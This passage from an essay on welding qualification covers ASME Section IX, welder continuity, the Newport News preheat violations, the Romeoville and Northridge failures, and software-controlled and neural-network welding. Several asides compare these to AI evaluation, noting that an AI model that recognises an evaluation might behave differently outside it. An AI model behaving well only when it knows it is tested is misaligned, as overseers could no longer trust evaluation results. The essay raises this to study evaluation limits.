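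Those three plate tests don't fully cover smaller pipe. On a 12-inch pipe connection, they qualify the welder for flat and horizontal groove welds, but not vertical or overhead ones. To cover those, the shop might use the 6G test, in which the welder works all the way around a pipe fixed at a slant. Passing it qualifies the welder for all positions on plate and pipe, within the limits on diameter. The rules thus let a hard test qualify a welder for easier work, much as ISO lets a test on a steel that is difficult to weld cover some easier steels.

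A welder who fails may retest immediately, but must make two passing coupons in a row for each position failed. After further training, one passing coupon is enough.

### Tests that imitate the job

A standard test coupon has plenty of room around it, but pipes in a ship's engine room often run close to walls and other pipes. For welders who will work on piping in cramped spaces aboard ship, the Coast Guard requires obstructions around the test joint, arranged as the regulation illustrates. Welders who will work on very cold vessels must also show that they can weld to the special low-temperature procedure, in the position it prescribes.

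For fillet welds, Section IX also lets a shop test a welder on a mock-up of the production assembly. An inspector may ask for this to see the welder handle the actual shape and size of the job. But passing this more realistic test qualifies the welder only for that configuration, metal thickness and weld size, while the standard coupon covers a wider range. According to the practitioner's guide, the committee chose the standard coupon's dimensions deliberately and can't assume that someone else's mock-up is equivalent.

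The Coast Guard lets welders take their test records to another plant or company if the local officer in charge of marine inspection authorises the transfer, but it doesn't let procedure approvals move. The old employer must send copies of the welder's test records, employment records and identifying details, and the new employer must accept the welder as qualified. The officer may also accept welders qualified by other federal agencies or by the American Bureau of Shipping, a private body that sets standards for ships.

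The Coast Guard exempts operators of fully automatic welding machines from performance tests. ASME requires the tests and has a separate list of variables for these operators. The Coast Guard does not explain the exemption in its rule, but presumably it assumes that the operator's hand no longer affects the weld.

### Six months without welding

Unlike a PQR, a welder's qualification can lapse. A 2024 forum question by Beau18, *QW-193.2 qualification and continuity requirements*, quotes the rule in QW-322.1 that the qualification remains valid "provided no more than 6 months have passed" since the welder last used the process. Each use restarts the six months, so someone who welds regularly may never have to take another test.

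Only the welding process counts toward keeping a qualification, so a stick welder who passed an overhead test in 2016 and has made only flat seams since is still qualified to weld overhead. Beau18 asked whether an ordinary weld every six months would also preserve a qualification gained on a special mock-up that a customer had required. The quoted wording suggests that it would, though the customer may not have intended that.

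The shop keeps a log to prove that each welder has used each process recently enough to stay qualified. If a qualification expires, QW-322.2 allows the welder to renew it by welding one test coupon of any thickness, in any position. Passing the test restores all the welder's previous qualifications for that process.

Section IX also ends a qualification, even for someone who welds every day, when there is a specific reason to doubt the welder's ability. *Validity Of Welder Qualification* gives the example of a systematic pattern of defects. To requalify, the welder has to repeat the original test for the work in question, rather than weld one easy coupon. The same article reports that some firms retest all their welders every year, or make them use a process every three months, although the code requires neither.

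ISO 9606-1, the international standard for testing welders of steel, also has a six-month check but adds periodic revalidation. A firm can either retest its welders every three years or use X-rays, ultrasound or destructive tests to examine two of each welder's recent production welds every two years. According to TWI (2023), firms working under Europe's Pressure Equipment Directive need a third party to verify the two-year revalidation, whereas Section IX leaves the six-month check to the manufacturer.

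The two-year check is evidence that the welder still makes good welds, while ASME's log only shows that the welder has been welding. ASME's approach is easier to defend in a shop that regularly X-rays its production welds, because a decline in someone's work should show up there and lead to revocation. Where few welds are X-rayed, a welder could get worse for years without anyone having a specific reason to act. TWI reports that third parties in Europe increasingly accept ASME-qualified welders if their records include a two-year revalidation. TWI said this while announcing a software feature for recording such revalidations, so it had a commercial interest, but the feature would have little use if nobody were asking for them.

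### Skipped preheating at Newport News

These rules do little about a capable welder who decides not to follow the procedure. In September 2024 Jennifer Boykin, president of Newport News Shipbuilding in Virginia, told staff in *Serious and Disappointing News to Share* that certain welds on submarines and aircraft carriers did not meet the yard's standards, and that some of the welders had "knowingly violated weld procedures". The Navy has its own rules for qualifying procedures and welders, so this was not a failure of Section IX, but the Navy's system also relies on testing both.

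On October 3 the Navy Secretary, Carlos Del Toro, wrote to Congress about 26 ships. Three of them, the carrier *George Washington* and the submarines *Hyman G. Rickover* and *New Jersey*, were already in service. *Navy Says 26 Ships Affected by Faulty Welds at Newport News Shipyard* (2024) reports that the yard had also found faulty welds on the other 23, while Air Force Times' *Navy identifies three vessels impacted by faulty shipyard weld work* (2024) says the Navy was still examining them. Del Toro said the welds were not on parts that affected safety or operations. The company and the Navy both referred the matter to the Justice Department.

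The welders had skipped preheating. Michael Fabey, in *Shipbuilders, US Navy to assess amount of rework needed*, reported in December that about two dozen of the yard's roughly 1,700 welders, or about 1.4 per cent, had heated the metal for too short a time or not at all. Investigators identified these welders because they or someone else at the yard had reported it, so the figure would leave out any who went unreported. A company spokesman said early on that there was no sign of malicious intent.

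Nothing in these accounts suggests that the procedures were wrong or that the welders didn't know how to weld. A qualification test probably wouldn't have caught the problem, because welders know when they are welding a test coupon, and someone who skips the preheat on a busy shift can still do it properly with an examiner nearby. An AI model that recognises an evaluation could raise the same difficulty. A rule like ASME's six-month one wouldn't have helped either, since welds made without preheat would have counted as recent use of the process.

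Inspecting the finished weld is also a poor substitute for watching the welder, because an X-ray doesn't show how warm the plate was when welding began. In December the yard and the Navy had only just developed a method to decide which welds needed repair.

The yard learned of the problem from its own workers, some of whom called a company hotline. About two weeks after the first message, Boykin wrote in *Welder Update* that the yard was talking with all its welders, reviewing how it prepared jobs and checked completed work, and increasing oversight to confirm that people followed procedures. Boykin did not mention retesting the welders' skill, which would have done little about this fault.

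Oversight depends on honest inspectors, and two inspectors at the same yard, Newport News, had previously admitted to dishonesty. According to gCaptain's *Did sabotage stall the Navy's newest nuclear aircraft carrier*, one admitted in 2009 to falsifying inspection reports, and other inspectors had to review welds on nine submarines and four carriers. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Former NNS Inspector Plead Guilty to Falsely Certifying Welds* (2019) describes the other case, in which a former inspector hired in 2012 to inspect welds on submarines and aircraft carriers pleaded guilty in 2019 to making a false statement.

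## Weld failures that code tests did not cover, at Romeoville in 1984 and Northridge in 1994

At Newport News, welders skipped a preheat that their procedures required. Welders who repaired a refinery vessel in Romeoville, Illinois, in 1974 also worked without preheat, but the code didn't require it. In 1984 the vessel broke beside one of their welds, and the explosion and fire killed 17 people. In 1994 the Northridge earthquake in Los Angeles cracked welded joints of a type that the local building code prescribed.

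### The tower at Romeoville

The Romeoville vessel belonged to the Union Oil Company of California. It was an amine absorber, a steel tower that removed hydrogen sulphide from liquid propane and butane. The fuel entered near the bottom and rose through a solution of monoethanolamine (MEA) in water, which ran down the tower and absorbed the hydrogen sulphide. The manufacturer built the tower in 1968 to Section VIII of the ASME code, with a wall of one-inch SA-516 Grade 70 steel.

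Around 5:30 on the evening of July 23, 1984, workers saw vapour jetting from a horizontal crack near the bottom of the tower. *Secretary of Labor v. Union Oil Company of California*, the rulings of OSHRC, the commission that hears disputes over federal workplace-safety citations, describes the operators' response. The crack was then six to nine inches long. Wayne Kielma, the outside operator, stood on top of an eight-foot ladder to reach the valves that would have isolated the tower, but couldn't get enough leverage to turn them. By the time he came down, the crack was up to two feet long.

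The tower broke in two at 5:53, and the top 14 metres landed about a kilometre away. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) asked the National Bureau of Standards, the government's measurement laboratory, to find the cause. The bureau reported its findings in *Examination of a Pressure Vessel That Ruptured at the Chicago Refinery* (McHenry, Shives and colleagues, 1986).

### How the weld cracked

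Hydrogen sulphide corrodes steel and releases single atoms of hydrogen, which can pass into the metal. Most escape harmlessly on the other side, but atoms that meet a speck of foreign material in the plate combine into hydrogen gas. The pressure of the trapped gas splits the steel or raises a blister. Inspectors found blisters in the tower's second ring in 1972, and Union Oil replaced the ring in 1974.

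The tower stayed upright during the repair. Welders fitted three curved plates into the gap and stick-welded them along three vertical seams between the plates and two horizontal seams around the tower. The first contractor did the job badly, so Union Oil had those welds removed and hired a second contractor. *Factors Affecting Inservice Cracking of Weld Zone in Corrosive Service* (Schmeilski, 1986), an article from the Illinois boiler-safety division, reports that the welders used neither preheat nor post-weld heat treatment. The ASME code required neither for this steel at a thickness of one inch or less.

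Without preheat, the heat-affected zone (HAZ) in inch-thick plate can cool fast enough to form martensite, a hard and brittle crystal structure. Later weld passes can reheat and soften the martensite, but they didn't reheat the last of it near the surface. Schmeilski gives a hardness of up to 45 on the Rockwell C scale in the HAZ and less than 20 in the plate itself. Industry experience was that steel with a hardness of up to 22 resists cracking even when it absorbs hydrogen, and that steel above about 40 cracks easily.

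Cracks started on the inside of the tower, in the hard strip beside the weld. They ran straight for a millimetre or two until they reached softer steel, then zigzagged outward as hydrogen gas opened small splits in the plate that joined together. McHenry and colleagues could trace the old cracks because sulphide had left a black deposit on their surfaces. There were four, the longest 800 millimetres, and together they covered between a third and two-fifths of the circumference, depending on who measured.

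When that crack had gone through more than 90 per cent of the wall, the remaining sliver tore and the tower began to leak. The stress on the steel was low. For the pull along the length of a tower, engineers multiply the pressure by the radius and divide by twice the wall thickness. With the pressure in megapascals and the lengths in millimetres:

stress = (1.38 × 1,300) / (2 × 25.4) = 35 megapascals

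That is about 7 per cent of the minimum tensile strength of Grade 70 steel. To explain how the tower could break at such a low stress, the bureau calculated that the tip of an 800-millimetre crack would open by 0.064 millimetres. Samples cut from the HAZ of the repair welds withstood an opening of at least 0.17 millimetres before they failed, so the tower should have leaked without bursting. The bureau then soaked more samples in an acidic solution of hydrogen sulphide. These failed at openings of between 0.064 and 0.096 millimetres, so hydrogen had probably reduced the steel's toughness by more than half.

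TWI's *Union Oil Amine Absorber Tower* mentions a later analysis that explains the fracture by residual stress, the tension that welds leave in the surrounding metal as they cool and contract. When the analysts added this stress to the stress from the pressure, they predicted a fracture even in steel without hydrogen. TWI's own conclusion includes both causes. Post-weld heat treatment (PWHT) would have helped with either, because it softens martensite and relieves residual stress.

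### Whether the repair procedure was qualified

The bureau's report does not show whether the contractor had qualified its welding procedure. McHenry and colleagues write that they never received the details of the repair, and the bureau's field investigators had listed the welding procedures among the records they still needed. In the OSHA case, the judge faulted Union Oil for not checking the welds for hardness or cracks. The judge did not base the finding on an unqualified procedure, but that is only weak evidence that the contractor's procedure was qualified.

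It may not have made much difference. The bureau tested metal from the repair itself, and it did well on the kinds of test that a code would ask for:

| Check on the repaired section | Result |
|---|---|
| Visual inspection and X-rays, 1974 | Union Oil returned the tower to service |
| Water pressure test, 1974 | Held 345 pounds per square inch, 1.5 times the design pressure |
| Tension tests, after the accident | Plate and weld metal met their specifications |
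| Charpy impact tests, after the accident | Weld metal and HAZ were tougher than the plate |
| Rockwell hardness, after the accident | Mostly uniform across the joint |
| Microhardness, after the accident | Over 400 on the Knoop scale in the HAZ of the horizontal seams |
| Toughness after soaking in hydrogen sulphide solution | Less than half the toughness in air |

These weren't exactly Section IX tests. The bureau pulled strips cut along the weld rather than across it, and it took the heat-affected zone samples for the impact tests from the upper horizontal seam, not the lower one that broke. Still, the results make it unlikely that the usual tension and bend tests would have exposed the problem, and even the impact tests required for cold service would probably have missed it.

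A hardness test might also have missed the dangerous strip. OSHRC's judge criticised Union Oil for not using its portable hardness tester on the repair, as it had on the tower in 1972. But the strip was so narrow that the bureau's ordinary hardness readings gave only one clear hint of it. It showed up properly only when technicians made tiny indentations and measured them under a microscope.

The three vertical seams in the new ring give another reason for doubt. Welders made them during the same repair and in the same steel, but their HAZ measured only 206 to 240 on the Knoop scale and contained no martensite. McHenry and colleagues attributed this to slower cooling, because the welders had filled these joints in fewer passes. A change of position doesn't require a new procedure test for an ordinary vessel, so the contractor could have tested a vertical coupon, found a soft HAZ, and still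 been qualified to make the hard horizontal seams.

The old plate also differed from anything a contractor would normally use for a coupon, because it had spent four years absorbing hydrogen. The bureau welded fresh samples of the tower's steel at room temperature, and they didn't crack. To imitate the old plate, it then soaked a piece from the ring below the repair in hydrogen sulphide solution, chilled it to 1°C and welded it without preheat, and this piece cracked. McHenry and colleagues thought most of the damage came from the years of service after the repair rather than from such cracking. But *Amine Absorber Catastrophic Failure* (Marsh, 2023), a summary for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, lists among the root causes the lack of a "bakeout", which means heating the old plate to drive off hydrogen before welding.

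### Ten years of inspections

Union Oil shut the tower down every two years and inspected it. The inspectors mainly looked at the inside and measured the wall's thickness with ultrasound. They sent the beam straight into the wall, which is of little use for finding a crack that runs from the inside surface toward the outside. The refinery also had equipment for magnetic-particle inspection, in which fine particles gather at surface cracks. The bureau used this method after the accident and found signs of several hundred cracks near the horizontal repair seams.

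The company had reasons to inspect more closely. In 1976 it found blisters all over the bottom ring and covered the ring with a liner of Monel, a nickel-copper alloy. A tray inside the tower was in the way, so for part of the circumference the liner stopped ten inches below the repair weld. In April 1984, three months before the rupture, inspectors noted six more blisters within a foot of that weld. They also correctly recorded that every thickness reading was above nominal, but this had little bearing on the danger.

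The inspector who took the notes that April was a trainee with the title of Inspection Supervisor. The department head certified the inspection to the state without seeing the vessel. The judge found that Union Oil had wilfully exposed its workers to a known hazard and set the maximum penalty for that charge, $10,000. A federal appeals court disagreed that the violation was wilful, and the commission cut the penalty to $1,000.

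### What the industry changed

Other refineries had the same problem. The National Association of Corrosion Engineers (NACE) formed a task group in September 1984 and surveyed similar equipment. Early results showed cracks in about 60 per cent of 24 amine absorbers, including 12 of the 14 that used MEA. In April 1986, OSHA's director of field operations told regional offices to warn refineries (Miles, 1986, *Potentially Hazardous Amine Absorber Pressure Vessels Used in Refinery Processing*). Miles singled out field repair welds without stress relief as especially prone to cracking.

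Inspectors then checked other kinds of vessels that handled wet hydrogen sulphide. *Ways to Deal with Wet H2S Cracking Revealed by Study* (Buchheim) reports that about a quarter of all those inspected had cracks, and that refiners replaced a significant number of them. *Guidelines for Pressure Vessel Safety Assessment* (Yukawa, 1990), a handbook for OSHA staff, describes several kinds of service in which inspectors had found cracks in 30 to 50 per cent of vessels. Companies may well have started with the vessels they were most worried about, so these figures probably overstate how common cracking was, but they are still far too high for Romeoville to have been a freak accident.

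The NACE group later studied cracking caused by amines, which isn't quite what happened at Romeoville. In *Survey Updates Amine Stress Corrosion Cracking Data*, Bagdasarian, Shargay and Coombs (1992) found that all but one of the cracks in their updated data, which covered amines other than MEA, were in equipment that had not been stress-relieved. They concluded that stress relief usually prevents this type of cracking. Their case would be stronger if they had reported how much of the uncracked equipment had also gone without stress relief.

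Marsh concludes that owners should apply post-weld heat treatment (PWHT) to all equipment in monoethanolamine (MEA) service, whatever its temperature. The code treats PWHT as an essential variable, so a contractor who adopts this advice has to requalify the welding procedure, but the code had not required PWHT for the Romeoville tower.

Schmeilski writes that ASME's design rules don't fully account for how steel and its contents interact, and that the code leaves this to designers, owners, contractors and inspectors. For many corrosive environments, "Reliance on only the ASME Code rules is not enough." Someone who understood hydrogen damage had to choose the welding procedure. At Romeoville, Union Oil's own inspection engineer had known since the 1960s that hard welds could crack where hydrogen was present.

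Much of the response therefore went into guidance for particular kinds of service. The American Petroleum Institute issued a recommended practice on cracking in amine units. *Analysis of the Catastrophic Rupture of a Pressure Vessel*, a later account by the bureau, by then renamed NIST, says that plants changed their inspection plans after the findings appeared in engineering journals. The bureau also developed a course for OSHA inspectors, which about 230 had taken by the time of that account. A federal process safety rule that took effect in May 1992 requires plants to inspect equipment according to recognized "good engineering practices", which made it harder for refineries to treat the industry's guidance as optional.

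### The joint that the building code prescribed

At Romeoville, the tests left out the hydrogen that the weld would be exposed to in service. At Northridge, the steel frames failed under the kind of load that engineers had tested for, but the laboratory joints differed from the ones contractors built. AI evaluations can likewise leave out conditions of use or test a different system from the one people end up using.

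The Northridge buildings came under the Uniform Building Code, which many cities in the western United States had adopted. Sections VIII and IX did not apply to them.

Many of the buildings relied on steel moment frames, which resist sideways shaking through stiff joints between beams and columns. A steel beam has flat flanges along its top and bottom, joined by an upright web. In the standard joint, workers on the building site welded both flanges to the column and bolted the web to a plate on the column. In a severe earthquake the end of the beam was supposed to bend permanently and absorb energy while the welds held. The 1988 edition of the code prescribed this joint, so an engineer could use it without testing it.

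The evidence came largely from tests that Egor Popov and colleagues ran at the University of California, Berkeley, around 1970. They pushed the ends of 18- and 24-inch-deep beams back and forth, and most bent well past the point of permanent deformation before anything broke. By the 1990s, designers were saving money by putting a building's earthquake resistance into fewer frames with heavier beams, often 30 to 36 inches deep. The flanges of a deeper beam have to stretch more for the same amount of bending, which puts more strain on the welds.

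The materials had changed as well. The usual beam steel, A36, has a minimum yield strength of 36,000 pounds per square inch, but by then mills were selling A36 with a yield strength nearer 50,000. A stronger beam puts more force on the weld because it starts to bend at a higher load. Many contractors had also adopted a fast welding wire called E70T-4, whose specification set no minimum for impact toughness.

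The bottom flange was awkward to weld on site because the welder had to work from above and stop each pass at the web, which left flaws near the middle of the joint. Contractors usually left the steel backing bar in place. The bar created a notch at the root of the weld, where many of the fractures started, and made flaws there hard to find with ultrasound.

In 1993 Michael Engelhardt and Ahmed Husain of the University of Texas published tests in which several joints of this type broke before the beam had bent very far. The code still prescribed the joint when the Northridge earthquake struck on January 17, 1994.

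### Withdrawing the joint and finding a replacement

None of the steel frames in Los Angeles collapsed, and many of the buildings looked almost undamaged. Engineers often found the fractures only after stripping fireproofing from the joints. They eventually reported damage in more than 100 buildings, and some later counts exceed 150. The exact number is uncertain because inspectors also counted small flaws at the roots of welds, and researchers later concluded that many of these dated from construction.

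*Fracture Toughness and Brittle Failure in Critical Pressure Equipment*, a consultancy paper that discusses both Northridge and Romeoville, attributes the joint failures to stresses left by welding. These stresses probably contributed, but they don't explain why joints did better in the early tests, since those joints were welded too. The changes in beam size, steel, welding wire and site work explain the difference better, although nobody can say how much each mattered in a given building.

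In September 1994 the publisher of the Uniform Building Code removed the prescribed joint from the code in an emergency change. Engineers now had to show, by cyclic tests or calculations based on such tests, that any joint they used would survive the expected bending. The Federal Emergency Management Agency funded a research programme, costing about $12 million, to find out what had gone wrong and what to build instead. SAC, a partnership of California engineers and universities, ran the programme and published design guidelines in 2000.

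In the laboratory, full-size joints built the old way often broke with little permanent bending of the beam, much as they had in the earthquake. Researchers got better results when they used tougher weld metal, removed the backing bar from the bottom flange, and made a smoother opening in the web for the welder. Another solution is the reduced beam section, in which the fabricator cuts curved pieces out of the flanges a short distance from the column. The beam then bends at the cuts, which puts less strain on the weld.

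### How AISC qualifies a joint now

The American Institute of Steel Construction (AISC) has since put the testing rules into its standard AISC 341. A laboratory builds a beam-to-column joint and bends it back and forth in steps of increasing size. For the most demanding class of frame, the joint must reach a drift angle of 0.04 radians and still carry at least 80 per cent of the beam's nominal bending strength. At that angle, the top of a storey 13 feet high moves about 6¼ inches sideways relative to the bottom.

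AISC 341 also limits how far an engineer may extrapolate from a test. The tested beam must be at least 90 per cent as deep as the beam in the building and, in this class of frame, at least 75 per cent as heavy per foot. A test on a 24-inch beam therefore covers beams up to about 26.7 inches deep, so the Berkeley tests couldn't have qualified a 36-inch beam. Section IX allows much more extrapolation in thickness, and a test on a half-inch coupon can qualify a welder's procedure for one-inch plate. Its committee could rely on decades of experience with thicker welds, while AISC's committee had just seen an extrapolation fail.

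Other limits cover materials and site work. The steel in the test beam can't be more than 15 per cent weaker than the typical strength of the steel in the building, which guards against testing a weaker beam and building with a stronger one. The laboratory has to weld in the same position as on site, with the same treatment of backing bars and the same access holes. These conditions serve much the same purpose as essential variables, and several correspond directly to changes between Berkeley and Northridge.

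Few projects could afford their own full-size tests, so a second standard, AISC 358, lists joints that engineers may use without testing them again. A review panel examines the test results for each joint and sets limits on its use. The limits for the reduced beam section include a maximum nominal beam depth of 36 inches, a maximum beam weight of about 300 pounds per foot, and a minimum ratio of span to depth.

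Engineers can again take a joint from a book and build it, as they could in 1988. But the book now limits each joint to the sizes and details that the evidence supports, and an engineer who wants to go outside those limits needs results from at least two cyclic tests that match the new design.

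## How the welding code adapted to software-controlled welding

AISC and ASME both set limits on work that people plan in advance. Many modern welding machines use software to change the voltage and current during the weld, far faster than a person could. ASME revised Section IX in 2010 to allow for this. Engineers have since built machines in which neural networks, programs that learn from examples, also help position the wire and choose the settings.

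### A power source that controls its own voltage

In gas metal arc welding, a motor feeds a thin wire into the arc while shielding gas keeps air away from the molten metal. At some settings, the droplet on the end of the wire touches the weld pool and causes a short circuit. The current then surges and sprays metal over the plate. A waveform-controlled power source prevents most of this spatter with software that measures the arc's voltage and current up to 10,000 times a second and adjusts both. According to Sperko (2010), in *Summary of Changes in ASME Section IX, 2010 Edition*, the software can also control the shape of the droplets and how deeply the weld penetrates.

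The welder enters the type and size of wire, the gas and the wire's speed. A control marked "trim" or "arc length" allows some adjustment, but the welder can't set the voltage. Section IX required the WPS for this process to specify the voltage.

Ordinary meters also became unreliable for measuring the arc's energy. Sperko reports that the error could be as much as 30 per cent in either direction, with no consistent pattern that a shop could correct for. Teresa Melfi, a Lincoln Electric engineer on ASME's working group, explained in a 2010 article for the American Welding Society that the meters accurately showed average voltage and average current, but multiplying the two averages doesn't give the average power when both are changing quickly.

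Suppose an arc spends half its time at 30 volts and 300 amperes and the other half at 20 volts and 100 amperes. The meters show averages of 25 volts and 200 amperes, which multiply to 5,000 watts. The true average power is (9,000 + 2,000) / 2 = 5,500 watts, so the figure from the meters is 9 per cent low. If the arc instead alternates between 20 volts at 300 amperes and 30 volts at 100 amperes, the meter readings still give 5,000 watts, but the true average is 4,500.

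Meter errors matter for vessels that need impact tests, because a weld's heat input may not exceed the coupon's. With errors of up to 30 per cent, a reading of 39 kilojoules per inch could mean an actual heat input of anywhere from 30 to 56.

### Measuring the energy instead

The 2010 edition dropped the voltage requirement for waveform-controlled welding. The welding procedure specification (WPS) must instead give the welder the information needed to select the right program. Stick welding was already exempt from the voltage requirement, because a stick welder can't set the voltage either.

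For heat input, the committee added a method called QW-409.1(c). A suitable meter multiplies voltage by current thousands of times a second and adds up the results. The shop then divides the total by the length of the weld:

heat input = energy / length of weld bead

If the meter displays power, the shop multiplies it by the time the arc was on to get the energy. In Sperko's example, the coupon has qualified a maximum of 39 kilojoules per inch, so the limit for a 10-inch bead is 390 kilojoules. The welder can check the energy reading against that limit without knowing the voltage, the current or the travel speed. Many power sources could already calculate the energy, and some needed only a software update to display it.

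The limit applies to the energy that reaches the weld, whatever combination of volts and amperes supplied it, so ASME didn't have to approve the software or decide how it should shape the arc. ASME also didn't require a new test for welders, though Sperko thought the two kinds of machine differed enough that welders should get training and practice before switching from one to the other.

### When an old test still counted

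A shop that had qualified its procedure with a conventional power source could use the same procedure qualification record (PQR) for waveform-controlled welding. The heat input calculated from its meter readings had been accurate, so the shop only had to restate the heat input limit as energy per inch of weld.

Shops that had already welded coupons with waveform control but used ordinary meters didn't know how much heat the coupons had received. If the PQR recorded the machine's settings in enough detail, the shop could lay a bead on a spare plate at the same settings and measure the energy properly. Sperko thought the shop could skip even that if the WPS called for exactly the settings used on the coupon, but the qualification would then be valid only for that manufacturer, model and program. If neither option was available, the shop might have to weld another coupon, though normally only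 for impact tests.

Melfi's article for the American Welding Society includes a more lenient table. Under it, the old coupon supports production welding with either kind of power source, and the extra bead is an optional step that might benefit the user. Melfi's employer sells waveform-controlled machines, and its customers would have had to do the retesting. Sperko, then vice-chairman of the committee, was also giving a personal opinion, but he seems to have the better technical argument, because a limit does little if it is based on a reading that could be 30 per cent wrong.

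AI developers are often like a welding shop that has only a list of settings. They know that one checkpoint passed an evaluation with one system prompt, but not which measurable property of the model made it pass, so they can't safely assume that the result applies to another version.

### EPRI's tests of the new measurement

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit that does research for the energy industry, soon tested the new method. EPRI's *Instantaneous Power Monitoring for Gas Metal Arc Welding Process* (2011) describes welds made on stainless and carbon steel with two sizes of wire and power sources from two manufacturers. The engineers kept the travel speed and wire speed constant. The machines' displays agreed with an independent meter to within 3.45 per cent. This was reassuring because a shop that uses the display is relying on readings from the same machine that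 controls the arc.

The engineers also discarded some of their readings to imitate slower meters. At 1,750 readings a second they could still reconstruct the waveform well, but at about 437 it was badly distorted. ASME's definition specified only that measurements be made at "rapid intervals", and EPRI concluded that the code should set a minimum sampling rate.

The two machines made similar welds in three of the four combinations of wire and steel. With the thicker stainless wire, one machine delivered about 8 per cent more power, but its welds were wider and shallower by EPRI's measurements, although EPRI wrote that the other machine's weld was wider. EPRI advised fabricators to be cautious when they switch machines. It had not yet tested a third machine, and it measured the shape of the welds but not their toughness.

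### Welding guided by neural networks

With waveform control, a person still watches the weld pool and decides when to make corrections. TWI's *What is the function of sensing in machine welding* describes automatic welding as adaptive when the system uses sensor information about the joint to change how it operates. EPRI is developing an adaptive system with Germany's Fraunhofer Institute and the equipment maker Liburdi Dimetrics. One reason is the shortage of welders, which better recruitment alone is unlikely to solve (EPRI Journal, 2025).

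The system uses gas tungsten arc welding, in which the arc comes from a tungsten electrode that doesn't melt and a separate wire supplies the metal. A camera films the wire entering the weld pool, a laser scanner measures the groove's profile, and a microphone records the sound.

von Querfurth, Belhout and colleagues (2025), in *AI-driven autonomous adaptative feedback welding machine*, describe two neural networks. One outlines the weld pool, wire, electrode and other features in each camera image, so that software can calculate how far the wire has drifted. Belhout, von Querfurth and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Commercialization of Adaptive Feedback Welding Technology*, report that a control loop then keeps the wire in a consistent position.

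The researchers scored each outline by dividing the area that both the network and a human labeller marked by the total area that either marked. The average score was 0.94 for the wire and 0.78 for the weld pool. Some of the shortfall comes from the labels, because people also find it hard to see exactly where the pool ends. The network worked well on a flat-plate weld, although it had been trained only on welds in grooves. Even so, Tatman writes in *The Use of AI in Welding* (2026) that people must label more than 1,000 images by hand for each new application. EPRI hopes to reduce this to between 10 and 50.

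The other network predicts the cross-section of the next bead from the groove's profile and the voltage, current, travel speed and wire speed. The researchers trained it on about 230,000 profiles taken during 83 weld passes. They kept the base material, the wire position and any weaving constant, so its predictions don't account for changes in them.

This network makes more than 2,000 predictions a second, which is fast enough to search for good settings. In the procedure Tatman describes, the operator sets limits on the parameters and on the height and width of the final layer. The software predicts and scores the bead that each permitted combination of parameters would produce, then loads the best combination into the machine. It repeats the search after each pass, using the new profile.

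Separate limits on each setting do little to control heat input. The bead-predicting network was trained on currents of 120 to 350 amperes and travel speeds of 1 to 5 inches per minute. At a constant voltage, the highest current with the slowest travel puts in more than 14 times as much heat per inch as the lowest current with the fastest travel. For a vessel that needs impact tests, the software would also have to reject every combination above the coupon's heat input. Von Querfurth and colleagues propose searching for the best bead shape, but a well-shaped bead can still be brittle.

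### What Section IX requires of adaptive systems

Searches up to late 2026 found no ASME code case (an interim rule issued between editions) on adaptive or AI-controlled welding. Sperko mentions none in the summary of the 2025 edition. The committee may be discussing the subject without having published anything. ASTM International (2026), another standards body, announced in April that it had created a committee on AI in manufacturing. EPRI planned to launch a programme in late 2026 offering members "early influence over acceptance standards" for AI-driven welding.

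Section IX already has rules for a robot that builds whole parts out of weld metal. According to Sperko's *Summary of Changes to ASME Section IX, 2023 Edition* (2023), the manufacturer makes test pieces at the highest heat input and highest temperature between passes that it wants to use, and others at the lowest of both. It does this for the thinnest and thickest parts it plans to build, and production may then vary between the tested extremes. Under an earlier ASME code case for this process, the manufacturer must confirm that all production stayed within those bounds, according to slides from the NRC, the US nuclear regulator.

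A similar rule would suit an adaptive welder. The shop would test the extremes, record each production weld, and let the software choose anything between them. The shop could presumably retrain the neural network without repeating the procedure test, as long as the welds stayed within the tested range.

Qualifying the operator is more awkward. In Section IX's definition of machine welding, an operator watches the weld and either adjusts the controls or tells someone else to. In a joking example from Sperko's 2010 summary, the operator shouts for five more amps, and "Joe", who turns the knob, doesn't have to be qualified. The code tests the person whose judgement guides the weld. In EPRI's system, much of that judgement comes from the neural networks, for which Section IX has no performance test. According to CEI's software help page *ASME WPQ*, fully automatic welding typically has no operator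 variables to record either.

The 2023 edition may also let operators get out of practice. Using automatic equipment now also keeps an operator's machine-welding qualification valid, so someone could go years without making the adjustments that the qualification covers.

### Where a limit on heat input stops working

Heat input does not capture everything that affects toughness, and the 2025 rule on weaving reflects this. Sperko reports that a proposal to include weaving in the ordinary formula missed the deadline for the 2023 edition. EPRI's system can change the width of the electrode's side-to-side movement during a weld, so the formula's omission of weaving would have mattered for it. Software that searches thousands of permitted combinations is probably more likely than a human welder to end up with one that the committee never considered.

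Correcting one fault can also bring a weld closer to another limit. Tatman describes a system that monitors the shape of the weld pool for signs that new metal isn't fusing with the layer below. The system responds by slowing the travel and the wire, but slower travel at the same power raises the heat input. If the weld is already near its maximum heat input, the shop needs a rule for what happens next, such as stopping the arc and calling an operator.

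A weld can stay within every limit and still be defective. For example, a badly placed wire can cause a defect even when the heat input is acceptable. This is one reason the code requires separate tests for human welders and for procedures.

An AI developer can use limits of this kind for some risks, such as a cap on how much money an AI system spends or a block on its access to certain files. These limits will still work after a model update. But developers have no equivalent of an energy meter to show whether an answer is deceptive or would help someone build a weapon. They have to estimate that from samples of the model's behaviour, and an updated model may behave differently.

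### Sealing radioactive canisters at Hanford

EPRI planned to use its adaptive system to weld shut canisters of radioactive caesium and strontium at Hanford, a former plutonium production site in Washington State. Radiation makes it dangerous for people to work near the canister lids. According to the Department of Energy's *Hanford Site Crews Move First Radioactive Capsules to Dry Storage* (2026), Hanford's 1,936 capsules hold about a third of the site's radioactivity.

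The welding has gone ahead, but it isn't clear whether EPRI's neural networks controlled it. Tatman's 2026 slides still describe the deployment as planned for 2025. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (DNFSB), an independent federal agency, refers only to an "automated welding system". DNFSB (2026) reports that workers sealed and moved the fourth of 18 casks on June 3. *Waste Encapsulation and Storage Facility Project Managers Meeting Minutes, July 1, 2026* (Shore, 2026) records that a fifth was due to follow in mid-July.

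In the first demonstration, the welding equipment struck a shield because workers had missed a step in assembling the cask, according to DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending August 29, 2025* (2025). DNFSB's *Hanford Activity Report for the Week Ending September 12, 2025* (2025) describes a successful second attempt, in which the crew also showed how it would respond to a weld that failed visual inspection.

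To qualify the process, the contractor welded test assemblies while varying the welding parameters. It then inspected them with remote cameras, examined cut sections, tested for leaks with helium and applied a dye that seeps into surface cracks. The actual canisters get only a visual inspection, which the Department of Energy's local office approved in June 2024 because heat and radiation made the dye test impractical.

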